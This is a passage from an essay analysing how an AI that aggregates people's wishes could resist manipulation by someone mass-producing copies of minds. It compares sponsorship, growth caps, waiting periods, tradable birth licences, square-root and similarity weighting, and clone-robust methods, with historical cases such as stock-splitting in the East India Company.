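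Charging creators also assumes that they had a fair share to begin with. Thoma (2012) argues in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation* that it seems unacceptable to make parents pay in full when an unequal society has disadvantaged them. This is a serious objection to a money bond. Deducting weight instead largely avoids it, as long as everyone starts with a weight of one and can't be pressed into selling it.

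### Spreading the cost over everyone

The economist William Thomson studied how to divide a fixed supply among a growing number of people. In the 1980s he proposed a condition called *population monotonicity*, which requires that when someone new arrives and the supply stays the same, none of the existing members should gain. The condition expresses solidarity, in that nobody should profit when everyone has to make room. Equal division satisfies it by taking a little from each person.

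Sponsorship also satisfies this condition, but the newcomer's weight comes entirely from the sponsors. The table shows each person's share of the total weight after one newcomer joins a hundred members.

| Rule | Those who pay | Newcomer | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sponsors give 0.1 each | 0.90% | 1% | 1% |
| One member splits a share with a copy | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1% |
| Everyone makes room equally | 0.99% | 0.99% | – |

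No original member's share rises under any of these rules, so Thomson's condition doesn't help to choose between them. It doesn't stop Dr. Evil either, because when everyone gives up share equally, each copy he makes reduces his own share along with everyone else's. He gains only because the copies want what he wants.

A stricter version would not let a newcomer's arrival give any incumbent more of what they want from the AI. This would stop manufactured members, but it would also leave most newcomers without a say. If a newcomer's wishes change a decision in her favor, any incumbent with the same wishes also benefits. She could therefore have no influence on any question where even one incumbent agreed with her.

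### People created without payment

Someone will eventually create a person without giving up any of their own share. If the AI gives the new person no weight, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. If it gives them full weight by reducing everyone's share, a creator who wants to manipulate the count can ignore the rule. The AI could take the weight from the creator instead, but the creator has only enough for one newcomer.

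The 2013 suggestion that an illegal copy should receive all its maker's rights was meant to give the copy a reason to report the crime instead of cooperating in its own enslavement. Its proposer admitted that this would fail if someone designed a mind to be servile. It would also fail against anyone who cares more about a cause than about his own position. If he makes one copy that shares his views, the copy will use his vote and property just as he would have.

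It is also hard to say who the maker is. If a thief scans a woman's brain and copies her without her knowledge, she shouldn't have her rights transferred to the copy, so the penalty would have to fall on whoever did the copying. A rich man could then hire someone with no property to do it for him. And even when the penalty falls on the right person, the maker, rather than the copy, ends up without rights.

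A milder version would take away the maker's weight but not his basic legal protections. Any remaining copies would get the same protections and enough to live on, but no weight until they found sponsors. This would remove the reward for making copies in bulk, although someone would still have to pay for their upkeep.

People without sponsors would then depend on the goodwill of those who already had weight. Someone charming or useful might find ten sponsors quickly, while someone from an unpopular group might never find them. Sponsors could also demand promises about how the newcomer would vote. The AI could distribute dead members' weight among unsponsored people by lottery, but whoever had made the most unsponsored copies would hold the most tickets.

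Other people would never exist because nobody was willing or able to fund them. Whether that is a loss depends on population ethics. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, on some views creating good new lives matters so much that failing to create vast numbers of happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. On stricter "person-affecting" views, we have duties only to people who already exist, so we have no duty to create anyone.

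The designers could reduce the loss by letting people create minds without funding votes for them, provided that a bond covered the new minds' needs. These minds might live very well, but they would have no say in what the AI did to them, even if they differed from voting members only in having no sponsors.

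## Caps and waiting periods on new members

A price on new members lets rich people add more than poor people can. A cap limits the numbers directly. The word "cap" covers three rules. A *per-person cap* limits how many newcomers each member may add. A *total cap* limits how fast the membership may grow. A *group cap* limits the combined weight of any one group, however many people belong to it.

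### Per-person caps

Suppose a faction makes up a fraction *f* of the members. Each of its members adds *c* newcomers with the same wishes, and nobody else adds any. The faction has grown by a factor of 1 + *c* and the whole membership by a factor of 1 + *fc*, so the faction's share is now

*f*(1 + *c*) / (1 + *fc*).

A faction with 10% of the weight rises to 18% if each member adds one newcomer, and to 25% if each adds two. A faction that starts with a share *f* reaches half when each member adds 1/*f* − 2 newcomers, which is eight for a faction of 10% and 98 for a faction of 1%. The other members can restore the balance if each adds as many newcomers as each faction member did. Unlike matching Dr. Evil's trillion copies, adding one or two newcomers each is feasible, if they are willing to create people for that purpose.

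The protection is much weaker if newcomers may add members too. If a faction starts with one member for every 99 others and doubles each round while the others don't grow, it has 39% of the weight after six rounds and 56% after seven. A single copier among eight billion people needs 33 rounds to reach a majority, and how long that takes depends on the length of a round.

| Length of a round | A 1% faction passes half after | A single copier passes half after |
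|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 weeks | 33 weeks |
| One year | 7 years | 33 years |
| 18 years | 126 years | 594 years |

The delay the cap creates is therefore proportional to the length of a round, and the number of newcomers it allows matters less. If each member could add nine newcomers per round instead of one, the single copier would still need ten rounds.

A lifetime cap is stricter. If each member may add only one newcomer, a copier's lineage grows by one member per round and has 34 members after 33 rounds. If each may add two, and every newcomer does so in the round after arriving, the lineage has about 17 billion members after 33 rounds. Since a child has two parents, a lifetime cap of one each allows a couple two children, roughly enough to replace themselves. Families would need a higher cap to keep growing, but that would also let copies multiply.

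The designers could instead let only the original members add newcomers. A faction that started with 1% of the members and added one newcomer per original member each round would then need 98 rounds to reach half. But under this rule, people born later could never have children who counted.

All these figures are for members who use only their own allowances. But many people don't want children, and Dr. Evil could pay them to use their allowances on copies of him.

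### Total caps

Accomplices don't help an attacker get around a cap on total membership growth. If the membership can grow by at most 1% a year and no members die, it takes about 70 years to double. Someone who took every new place would need about that long to hold half the weight, however fast he made copies.

Children need places under the cap too. With eight billion members, a 1% cap provides 80 million places in the first year, but about 130 million babies are born. The AI could cap net growth instead, so that newcomers could also replace the roughly 60 million people who die each year. That would make room for all the babies, but it would weaken the protection. If one person's copies took every place and all the deaths were among other members, that person would have half the weight after about 37 years.

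Digital minds would make a limit on net growth weaker still. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. A company could therefore replace its independent-minded members with obedient ones without increasing the total.

A total cap also needs a rule for choosing who gets in. If the AI admitted people in order of application, Dr. Evil could fill the year's places immediately. If it held a lottery and he entered a trillion copies, babies would win only about 10,000 of the 80 million places. The obvious remedy is to divide the places among the existing members, which adds a per-person cap to the total one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest distributing reproductive permits by quota, and those permits could work this way.

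The AI could also keep separate quotas for births and for digital minds, so that babies wouldn't compete with copies for places. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need different reproduction rules from otherwise equivalent biological minds because digital minds are easier to copy. But an honestly created digital mind would still have to compete with Dr. Evil's copies.

### Tradable birth licences

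The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in such permits in 1964 to control population growth. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, he suggested giving each girl, as she approached maturity, certificates for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population steady. The certificates would come in tenths of a child, which he called "deci-children". A woman who collected ten, by purchase, gift or inheritance, could have one legal child. In another version, boys and girls would each receive eleven or twelve tenths.

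Boulding thought this would combine the least social control with the most individual freedom. A couple who wanted five children could buy licences from people who wanted none. He also expected the scheme to make incomes more equal in the long run, because the rich would have many children and become poorer.

Licences help defend against copying because money can't increase their number. If eight billion people each received 1.1 licences, there would be enough for 8.8 billion newcomers. A buyer who used a tenth of them for copies would have about 5% of the weight once all the licences had been used, if nobody had died. The buyer would need every licence in the world to get just over half. But each licence bought for a copy would mean one fewer child for somebody else. Boulding's hope about equality also fails for copies, since a digital mind may cost little to run and can start earning at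 once.

In 2009 the economist David de la Croix and the philosopher Axel Gosseries modelled how tradable licences to have children would affect inequality, and found that the effect depends on the price. Poorer families in their model tend to have more children, so when licences are cheap, they buy extra ones and money flows to the rich. When licences are expensive enough, poorer families sell them instead and the scheme benefits them. People who wanted licences for influence would push the price up, which would bring poor people more money for their licences but also make it harder for them to have children.

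De la Croix and Gosseries also found that allocating licences among countries in proportion to existing birth rates, instead of equally, could redistribute more to poor countries. For shared control, allocating this way would spare communities with large families a sudden loss, but it would also reward any group that had raised its birth rate in anticipation.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays when a newcomer starts to count. It is most useful against members added just before a decision. Dr. Evil had one week before the AI started, so a two-week wait would have kept his copies out of the first count.

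Parliament used a waiting period against a similar trick in the East India Company, which traded with Asia and came to rule much of India. Bowen (1991), in *The ‘Little Parliament’*, notes that before 1773 anyone with at least £500 of stock could vote in the General Court, the shareholders' assembly. Each holder had one vote, however much more they owned. But a man with £10,000 of stock could transfer £500 to each of 19 friends just before an election, which gave his side 20 votes, and the friends could return the stock afterwards. People called this "splitting".

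An Act of Parliament in 1767 condemned splitting as "a most unfair and mischievous Practice". From August of that year, stock carried a vote only after its owner had held it for six months. The Act exempted stock acquired by inheritance or marriage, presumably because people were unlikely to use either as a way to influence a company election.

The six-month wait made splitting riskier but did not end it. Before the election of directors in 1769, both main parties split stock early enough to meet the rule. They had to hold the stock through the winter, often with borrowed money, and some of those involved lost heavily when the price fell that May. In 1773 Parliament doubled the wait to a year and reduced the reward for splitting. As Bowen describes, £1,000 of stock now gave one vote and £3,000 gave two, so splitting £3,000 could turn two votes into three, rather than one into six as before.

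A waiting period is less risky for someone who copies minds than it was for these shareholders. Stored copies cost almost nothing to keep, and he doesn't have to trust 19 friends to give back his stock.

A waiting period also does little to slow growth if copies can make further copies while they wait. Suppose a copier's lineage doubles every week and each new copy must wait 18 years before it counts. The copier gains nothing for 18 years, but then the copies start to count in the order they were made, and within 33 weeks of that point they have more than half the weight. To slow the growth, the AI must also make newcomers wait before they can add members. If that wait is 18 years, the copier needs 594 years to pass half the weight, as shown in the last row of the earlier table.

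Increasing each newcomer's weight gradually works badly when there are very many newcomers. If each copy's weight rose steadily from zero to one over 18 years, a trillion copies made on the same day would match the combined weight of eight billion people in less than eight weeks.

### Whose clock to use

Countries already make children wait to vote, usually until they are 18. In the 2013 discussion of democracy among emulated minds, one participant suggested a similar delay for copies, to give them time to diverge from their originals. Another pointed out that parents may already teach children their values, but the children can't vote for 18 years.

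For digital minds, the length of an 18-year wait depends on whether it is measured in experienced time or calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom believe digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 18 years in less than a week, and one running a million times faster would do so in under ten minutes. If the AI used calendar time instead, the mind running a thousand times faster would experience 18,000 years before it had any say.

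How to measure a waiting period depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to let a child grow up, the wait should be measured in time the child experiences. A copy of an adult is already mature, but if the purpose is to let it diverge, it needs experience of its own, so time in storage should not count. The creator would then have to pay to run every copy throughout the wait, but could shorten the wait by buying faster hardware, which would favour the rich.

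If a waiting period is meant to give existing members time to notice a sudden increase in new members and respond, it has to be long enough for the slowest existing member. That means measuring it in calendar time, which is hardest on fast minds.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on lifespan. Nearly all children live long enough to vote, so an age limit treats people much the same over a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead owners to erase and replace digital minds very often. A mind that its owner deletes after a month would never count, even under a one-year waiting period.

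### Group caps and square-root weighting

A group cap lets a group grow but limits how much weight it gains by growing. The AI could set a ceiling for each group, such as 1% of the total weight, or give each group a weight equal to the square root of its size. A group of 100 would then count as 10, as in the bargaining rule with α = ½.

Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weighting in 1946 for assemblies in which one delegate votes for a whole country. If a country's *n* people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that a single vote decides the result falls as 1/√*n*. Giving the country's delegate a weight proportional to √*n* compensates for this, so people in large and small countries have about the same influence on the assembly.

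This argument doesn't apply to copies, because they don't decide independently. If 99 copies always agree with their original, he controls the group's entire weight of 10, which is ten times the influence of someone who counts alone. He gains far more if he can hide their connection to him. The table shows how the weight of the same 100 people depends on how they register.

| Registration | Combined weight |
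|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 10 |
| Four groups of 25 | 20 |
| 25 groups of four | 50 |
| 100 groups of one | 100 |

A ceiling has the same weakness, since a group that has reached it can split in two. Honest groups also have a reason to stay apart. The combined weight of two 50-person villages would fall from about 14 to 10 if they merged.

The first Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, used both a sliding scale and a ceiling for shareholders' votes. Alexander Hamilton had argued that one vote per share would make it too easy for a few large shareholders to control the bank, while one vote per shareholder would give large shareholders too little say. A holder of one or two shares had one vote, and the number of shares needed for each extra vote rose with the size of the holding. Nobody could have more than 30 votes. The last column below shows how many votes the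 same shares would carry if each had a different owner.

| Shares | Votes with one owner | Votes if each share has its own owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |

The charter also required people to hold shares for three months before voting them. The rule stopped last-minute transfers, but it did not stop someone who had put his shares in other people's names from the start.

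The clearest evidence of such evasion comes from the second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816 with the same limit of 30 votes. According to Financial History (2018), a small group in Philadelphia and Baltimore controlled much of the bank's stock and manipulated its price. In 1819 a House committee reported that many people had cast more than 30 votes each at the bank's first two elections. They claimed to be voting as attorneys for other shareholders, but the election judges knew that these voters owned the shares themselves.

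Congress responded by making anyone who offered more than 30 votes swear that they had no interest in the shares they voted for others. An oath might deter a banker who feared prosecution, but it would be less useful with copies, since each could truthfully swear to being a separate person with their own wishes.

### People beyond the cap

Once a cap is reached, it excludes the next person for a reason unrelated to them. Suppose each couple may add two members. Their third child gets no weight in the count, though she may be no different from her brothers in any relevant way and her parents had her because they wanted another child. If the family divided its weight equally instead, her brothers would have less, but she would have some.

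Communities with larger families lose most under a cap on new members. For example, suppose two communities have 1,000 couples each, with two children per couple in the first and four in the second. If the cap is 2,000 new members per community, all the children in the first count but only half of those in the second do. The other half have no say, even though nobody in their community was trying to gain influence.

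China's birth limits left many such children without official registration. For about 35 years, until 2015, the government allowed many couples only one child. Local officials often refused to register additional children until the parents paid a large fine, and people without registration had trouble going to school or getting medical care. The 2010 census found about 13 million unregistered people, and the government later said most of them were born in violation of the limits.

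Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even if those copies have the same moral status as everyone else, to reduce the incentive to create them. This is a good reason to give no political weight to Dr. Evil's trillionth copy, which he made to gain that weight, but a poor reason to exclude a third child whose parents never thought about political weight and would have had her anyway.

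A waiting list would be less harsh than permanent exclusion, but it could grow quickly. If the AI admitted new members equal to 1% of the membership each year, and 130 million babies were born each year, about 460 million children would be waiting after ten years. Admitting those who had waited longest first would let each of them in eventually, though later children would wait longer. The AI could shorten the list by raising the cap, but manufactured members could also take the extra places unless the AI could tell them apart from the children.

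## Weighting members by distinct origin

A cap on new members treats a couple's third child the same as Dr. Evil's trillionth copy, because it considers only the number of members. The AI could instead weight members by how distinct their minds are. Dr. Evil's copies share nearly all their memories and opinions, so together they might count for little more than one member. A child with her own mind and history would count in full.

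The AI could measure distinctness by comparing minds as they are now or by working out how much of their past they share. Both methods give the same result for a copy made yesterday. The results can differ for two minds that happen to think alike but have no shared past, or for two copies that remember the same childhood but have little in common after a century.

### Proposals from 2010

Several commenters on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed rules of this kind. One suggested weighting each mind by how much it diverges from the minds the AI has already scanned, "something like a reverse PageRank". (PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, favours pages that many others link to.) The Dr. Evils would form a cluster and together get slightly more than one vote. Taken literally, the rule would give full weight to the first of several similar people scanned and hardly any to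 the others, so the order of scanning would matter.

Blueberry considered counting hours of unique experience. If a man has lived for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, and his copy has one hour that differs, the copy adds 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry saw that enough copies would still win, and thought that ten trillion with one unique hour each should be enough. But ten trillion hours equals the experience of only 33 million such people. To match eight billion people, each of the ten trillion copies would need about ten days of unique experience.

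Blueberry's other idea was to ignore experience and look at wishes. If Dr. Evil wants to destroy the world, his own wish counts as 1, his first copy's as 1/10, the next copy's as 1/100, and so on. The sum

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …

never exceeds 10/9. But the same series would apply to everyone else. If eight billion people want the world to survive, their wish also counts for at most 10/9, so Dr. Evil has 47% of the weight on that question before he has made a single copy. False-name-proof voting rules have much the same defect, since they can't respond to a large majority either.

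### A general formula

A less drastic rule starts by giving every pair of minds a similarity between 0, for nothing in common, and 1, for identical minds. Each member's weight is one divided by the sum of their similarities to everyone, including themselves:

*wᵢ* = 1 / (*sᵢ*₁ + *sᵢ*₂ + … + *sᵢₙ*).

Someone who resembles nobody has a weight of one, and two identical minds have half each. Now suppose that *k* minds all have similarity *s* to one another and none to anyone else. Each one's similarities add up to 1 + (*k* − 1)*s*, so their total weight is

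*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

As *k* grows, this total approaches 1/*s* but never exceeds it.

| Minds in the group | Total if *s* = 0.99 | Total if *s* = 0.9 | Total if *s* = 0.5 | Total if *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 9.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 91 |
| No limit | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 | 100 |

Blueberry's limit of 10/9 is the same as the limit here for a similarity of 0.9.

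Statisticians use the same expression to calculate an *effective sample size*. If *n* measurements each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The mean of *m* independent measurements has variance σ²/*m*, so the *n* correlated ones are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. A pollster therefore learns less from a thousand people on one street than from the same number spread across the country.

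The last column of the table shows how much the rule reduces the weight of ordinary people. A thousand people with a similarity of only 0.01 count as about 91, or 0.09 each, while an eccentric who resembles nobody counts as one. A million people with the same similarity count as about 100, so the eccentric has about 10,000 times the weight of any one of them.

Commenters in 2010 raised informal objections to this kind of weighting. Tiiba imagined a "one party, one vote" election in which believers in Time Cube, an eccentric theory of time, would have only slightly less influence than the Democrats. PhilGoetz thought that measures of difference from information theory would give insane people a lot of weight and homogeneous cultures very little. He wrote that the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person.

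A less obvious fault is that the formula limits the copies' total weight to 1/*s*, but their share can still grow if they reduce everyone else's weight. Suppose eight billion people have a similarity of 0.01 to each other and to Dr. Evil's trillion copies, which have a similarity of 0.99 to one another. The copies' total weight is 1.01, as expected. But each person's similarities to the copies add up to ten billion, which reduces the eight billion people's total weight from about 100 to 0.79. Dr. Evil therefore has 56% of the weight.

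The AI could prevent this by treating any similarity below some cutoff as zero. With a cutoff above 0.01, each of the eight billion people would have a weight of one again, and Dr. Evil's copies would still have a combined weight of only 1.01.

### Keeping duplicates from affecting strangers

Computer scientists have studied this problem where nobody's rights are at stake, in the benchmarks (collections of test tasks) that developers use to compare AI models. If ten of a benchmark's tasks are nearly the same, a model that is good at that task gets an unfair advantage. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat the tasks as voters and ask how much each should count.

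Their *locality* requirement has the same purpose as the cutoff. Adding a near-copy of one task should leave the weights of all sufficiently different tasks almost unchanged. They also require every task to have some weight, tasks in symmetrical positions to have equal weights, near-identical tasks to have nearly equal weights, and small changes to the tasks to cause only small changes in the weights.

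They prove that a fairly simple method meets all these requirements. It places each task on a map, with similar tasks close together, and draws a circle of radius *r* around each one. Each point inside at least one circle is worth one vote, split equally among the tasks whose circles cover it. Two tasks at nearly the same place therefore share nearly all their votes, and when a task is duplicated, tasks at least 2*r* away lose almost no votes. The proof also covers maps with more than two dimensions, as long as distance works as in ordinary geometry.

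Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other requirements conflict with a further one that might seem natural, namely that near-duplicates together keep the weight the original had. Suppose the members are three near-identical copies and one unrelated member, so the copies share half of the weight. If the three copies differ equally from one another, each has a sixth. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one, so the third gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. This happens however small the differences are, so a trivial change in one copy could double its weight relative to another's.

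The designers must also supply the map, since Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to whoever uses the method. Their symmetry result fails if the designers measure distance along a grid, like a taxi's route through city blocks. They mention handling fake identities as a possible application, but only after somebody has detected the fakes.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any measure of distance and applies it to social media, where a campaign can use AI to write thousands of versions of the same message. Its main example links every pair of posts closer than some distance. Posts with exactly the same links form a class, and each class gets an equal share of the weight, which its posts divide equally. The method then averages these weights over all distances up to a threshold α.

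In a small simulation, they added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts. With equal weights, the variants took up nearly half of the feed, but their method gave the whole group about as much weight as a few independent posts. In further simulations, the group's share levelled off as they added more variants.

They also prove an upper limit on the campaign's weight that does not depend on the number of variants. The limit is the weight that posts near the target had before the attack, plus

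2*n*²ρ/α,

where *n* is the number of original posts and ρ is how far the variants spread from the target. (This is the case where all distances up to α count equally.) With 26 posts and variants that spread to 5% of α, as in the simulation, the added term is about 68. Since all the weights sum to one, the guarantee is empty in that case, although the method itself worked well. With eight billion members, the term would fall below 1% only if the copies' spread were more than 10²² times smaller than α.

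Another of their theorems means that rules based on such links can't satisfy Thomson's condition that no incumbent should gain when someone new arrives. For example, suppose Ann and Bea are linked as near-duplicates and ten other members are linked to nobody. Ann and Bea share one of eleven classes, so each has 1/22, or 4.5%. Then Cal arrives, who is close enough to be linked to Bea but too far from Ann to be linked to her. The three now have different links, so each forms a separate class, and Ann's share rises to 1/13, or 7.7%. If Ann could design minds, she would have a reason to create Cal. Averaging over many distances reduces her gain if Cal differs only slightly, but she can make him differ more.

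### Duplicate answers in AI training

Companies often train AI models by showing people two answers to a question and asking which they prefer. An algorithm uses many of these comparisons to learn a *reward function*, which scores answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicate answers in the data can substantially change the scores that the standard algorithm learns, even when people's preferences stay the same. It also proves that a weighted version of the algorithm avoids this, provided that people value similar answers similarly and the data accurately reflect how often people prefer each answer to every other answer.

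Their weight for an answer is the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They illustrate this with a square whose sides are one unit long. With answers at three corners, the one at the top right has 37.5% of the area. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a unit to its left gives the copy 39.5% and leaves the original with 2.5%. The other two answers lose little, as intended, but the copy takes nearly all of the original's weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise the method because it can give two nearly identical items very different weights.

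Procaccia and colleagues also tested both algorithms on AI-written descriptions of Paris, using an AI model to play three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates shifted the standard algorithm's top-scoring topic from romance to art but barely changed the weighted version's scores. This was one constructed case, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

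The experiment duplicated the answers, not the people who judged them. Applying these weights to members would mean weighting each member by the possible minds closest to them, so an eccentric would gain weight from all the nearby minds that could exist but don't. In 2010, a commenter made a related proposal to consult every possible human mind, so that making copies would be pointless. Wei Dai replied that the designers would need to define a human mind, perhaps by its distance from a prototype, and could get any result they wanted by choosing the prototype. If they used the average of all existing humans as the prototype, Dr. Evil's copies would shift it.

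### Discounts for shared groups

Comparing whole minds isn't yet possible, but people have already tried discounting votes and donations from those who belong to the same groups. Much of this work concerns *quadratic funding*, a way of adding public money to private donations. If donors give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives in total

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

A project gets no subsidy when one person gives it $100, but when 100 people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. The subsidy arises because expanding the square produces a term for every pair of donors, and each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 donors adds $2. One person would therefore gain a great deal by posing as 100 donors.

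*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) calls collusion and fraud the central vulnerabilities of quadratic funding. It recommends checking identities, auditing small groups that receive a lot of money, and fining cheats much more than they gained. It describes collusion as harder to deal with than fraud, because the system is also meant to encourage people to form communities.

A later approach builds the discount into the formula. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) introduced rules that reward cooperation between different kinds of people. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) presents a version in which the subsidy depends on pairs of social groups instead of pairs of individuals. The calculation for each pair depends on which donors belong to one group but not the other, so a project with supporters from many groups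 gets a larger subsidy than one whose supporters all belong to the same group. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests that the approach could guide public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment.

The same idea works for votes. The Plurality Network, a volunteer group, built a tool that discounts votes from people with shared affiliations. Partly as a joke, the group started with voters' workplaces and their political ideologies in the computer game Civilization VI. Communities can add other affiliations, such as where people live.

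These discounts depend on accurate information about groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* treats everyone who donates to the same project as a group. This avoids asking people about their private lives, but a copier could have each copy donate to a different project first. Dr. Evil could likewise find his copies jobs at different companies. Honest colleagues would still face the discount, because they have no reason to hide that they work together.

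### Measuring shared history

Measuring shared history doesn't require the AI to decide how alike two minds are. Conservation biologists face a similar problem when they decide how much evolutionary history each species represents. Their *fair-proportion index* divides each stretch of history equally among the living species that descend from it. If two species share 40 million years of ancestry and have been separate for 10 million, each gets its own 10 million years plus half of the shared 40 million, for a total of 30 million.

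An AI could do the same with years of experience. Suppose a man copies himself at 40, and he and his copy then live apart for 10 years. Each has 10 years of his own and half of the 40 they share, or 30 out of the 50 he remembers, so each has a weight of 0.6. After 40 years apart, each has 60 out of 80, or 0.75. In general, if one person becomes *k* minds at age *a* and they live apart for *t* years, the weight of each is

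(*t* + *a*/*k*) / (*a* + *t*).

This improves on dividing a lineage's weight permanently, because copies who become separate people gradually gain separate weight. An ordinary child would count as nearly one member, and so would each identical twin, because twins never shared a single mind.

The disadvantage is that the total grows with time, and for a large number of copies it grows very fast.

| Years apart after copying at 40 | Each of two minds | Two minds together | A trillion minds together |
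|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 200 billion |
| 40 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 500 billion |
| 160 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 800 billion |

After only about four months apart, a trillion copies would have as much combined weight as eight billion people. This formula has no ceiling like the similarity formula's 1/*s*. Fixing each lineage's total weight at one, and using the index only to divide that weight among its members, would restore a limit but also bring back the drawbacks of fixed lineage shares.

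The choice of clock matters here, as it does for waiting periods. If the four months are measured in experienced time, copies running at a thousand times human speed would finish them in under three hours. If they are measured in calendar time, the copies could spend them in storage. The AI could count whichever time is shorter, so he would have to run all trillion copies for the full four months. That would be much more expensive than storing a compressed archive, though it might still be cheap for what he would get.

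Another commenter in 2010 suggested weighting minds by how many computing cycles they were likely to run in future. A copy that never ran would count for nothing, and a huge number of very slow minds could not outvote a smaller number running at human speed. The commenter admitted that the rule would favour people who could afford more computing power, but thought their advantage would be smaller than if every mind had equal weight. The rule would also give a fast mind more weight than a slow one with the same claim to be heard.

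### Manufactured difference

To get around a similarity rule, Dr. Evil would need his copies to differ by more than one unique experience each, but he could choose differences he doesn't care about. One copy could speak Finnish and love opera, another could be a devout vegetarian who remembers a childhood in Peru, and both could still want the world shaped according to his will. If this lowered the copies' similarity from 0.99 to 0.01, the limit on their combined weight would rise from about 1 to 100. If their similarity fell below the AI's cutoff, each copy would count in full.

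The AI could compare only the wishes relevant to the decision. Differences in language and childhood would then not count, but people who honestly agreed would look like copies, and the rule would be close to Blueberry's series. A designer therefore has to choose between a broad measure that is easy to fool and a narrow one that discounts real majorities.

Berriaud and colleagues expect attackers on social media to place their variants just beyond the threshold α. They suggest that defenders estimate how far a post can drift before it stops promoting the original claim, and set the threshold accordingly. This is reasonable for posts, because a post that differs enough from the original will no longer help the campaign. It works less well for minds, because a person can differ from Dr. Evil in almost every respect and still vote as he does.

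Similarity rules also let someone attack an opponent by copying her. Suppose an enemy makes 99 near-copies of Ann that have a similarity of 0.99 to her and to one another but take his side on the question at stake. Her weight falls from one to about 0.01, and his side gets the other 0.99 or so. Weighting by shared history has the same problem just after the copying, because the copies share all of Ann's past. Both rules therefore need a way to establish whether she agreed to be copied. Otherwise, someone whose brain scan was stolen could lose most of her weight to the copies made from it.

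### Agreement reached independently

The strongest argument for discounting copies is that their agreement gives the AI very little evidence. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they are instead copies who always agree, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

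This also shows why the AI shouldn't discount people merely for agreeing. If 600 people each reached the same answer on their own, treating them as near-duplicates would throw away good evidence that the answer is right.

Comparing minds after extrapolation would make the mistake worse. People who know more and think more carefully may come to agree because they have found better reasons, and coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to act on that kind of agreement. If the AI measured similarity only after working out what everyone would want, the members who agreed most would lose weight to those who still disagreed with everybody. It would be safer to compare the minds as they were before extrapolation and to ask what caused them to agree.

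Even agreement with a common cause doesn't always justify a discount. A thousand villagers who grew up with the same schools, religion and newspapers may offer little more evidence about the best policy than a hundred strangers would. But people also vote to protect their own interests, and all thousand villagers will have to live with the result. Weighting their votes by effective sample size accounts for how much the AI can learn from them but not for how many of them it could harm.

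Weighting by shared history handles some of these cases better than weighting by similarity. Baughn described two people who live on opposite sides of the world and are nearly identical by accident, and was unsure how the AI should treat them. A similarity rule would discount them, but the fair-proportion index would count each as one because they share no past. The index would also give full weight to the 600 independent thinkers and the thousand villagers.

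It would do the same for a million minds that somebody designed from scratch to share his opinions, if each had a separate life from the start. These minds have no past in common and agree because one person chose what they would want. To discount them, the AI would have to treat a common maker as a common origin. It would then have to explain why the villagers' parents and teachers, who also shaped what the villagers want, don't count as a common origin.

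## Establishing who descends from whom

To treat a common maker as a common origin, the AI has to find out who made whom. The other rules also depend on facts about the past, and anyone who wants extra weight has a reason to hide or forge the evidence.

| Rule | What the AI must establish | How a copier could cheat | How an honest person could lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen roll | That someone existed on the date | Backdate a copy's records | Having no records from that time |
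| Lineage shares | Which minds come from which | Present a copy as a newcomer with no ancestor | Having to share weight with strangers |
| Sponsorship | Who gave up weight or money, and whether they agreed | Forge a sponsor's consent | Paying for a newcomer they never sponsored |
| Per-person cap | Who made each newcomer, and how many others they have made | Hire people to pose as the makers | Finding their allowance already used up |
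| Distinct origin | How much of their past two minds share | Erase traces of the shared past | Resembling a stranger by chance |

An undetected copy does more damage under some rules than others. On a frozen roll, it gains nothing unless someone also forges evidence that it existed before the cutoff date. Under a total cap, undetected copies can take only the places available that year. Lineage shares alone have no such limit. If the AI traced 99.9% of Dr. Evil's trillion copies back to him, the other billion would each pass as the founder of a new lineage and together have 11% of the weight. To keep their share below 1%, the AI could miss no more than about one copy in 12,000.

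A false link mostly harms one person. If the AI mistook Dr. Evil's neighbour for one of his copies, her weight would fall from one to almost nothing, while everyone else's would hardly change. Designers who looked only at the overall result would therefore be too willing to accept such mistakes.

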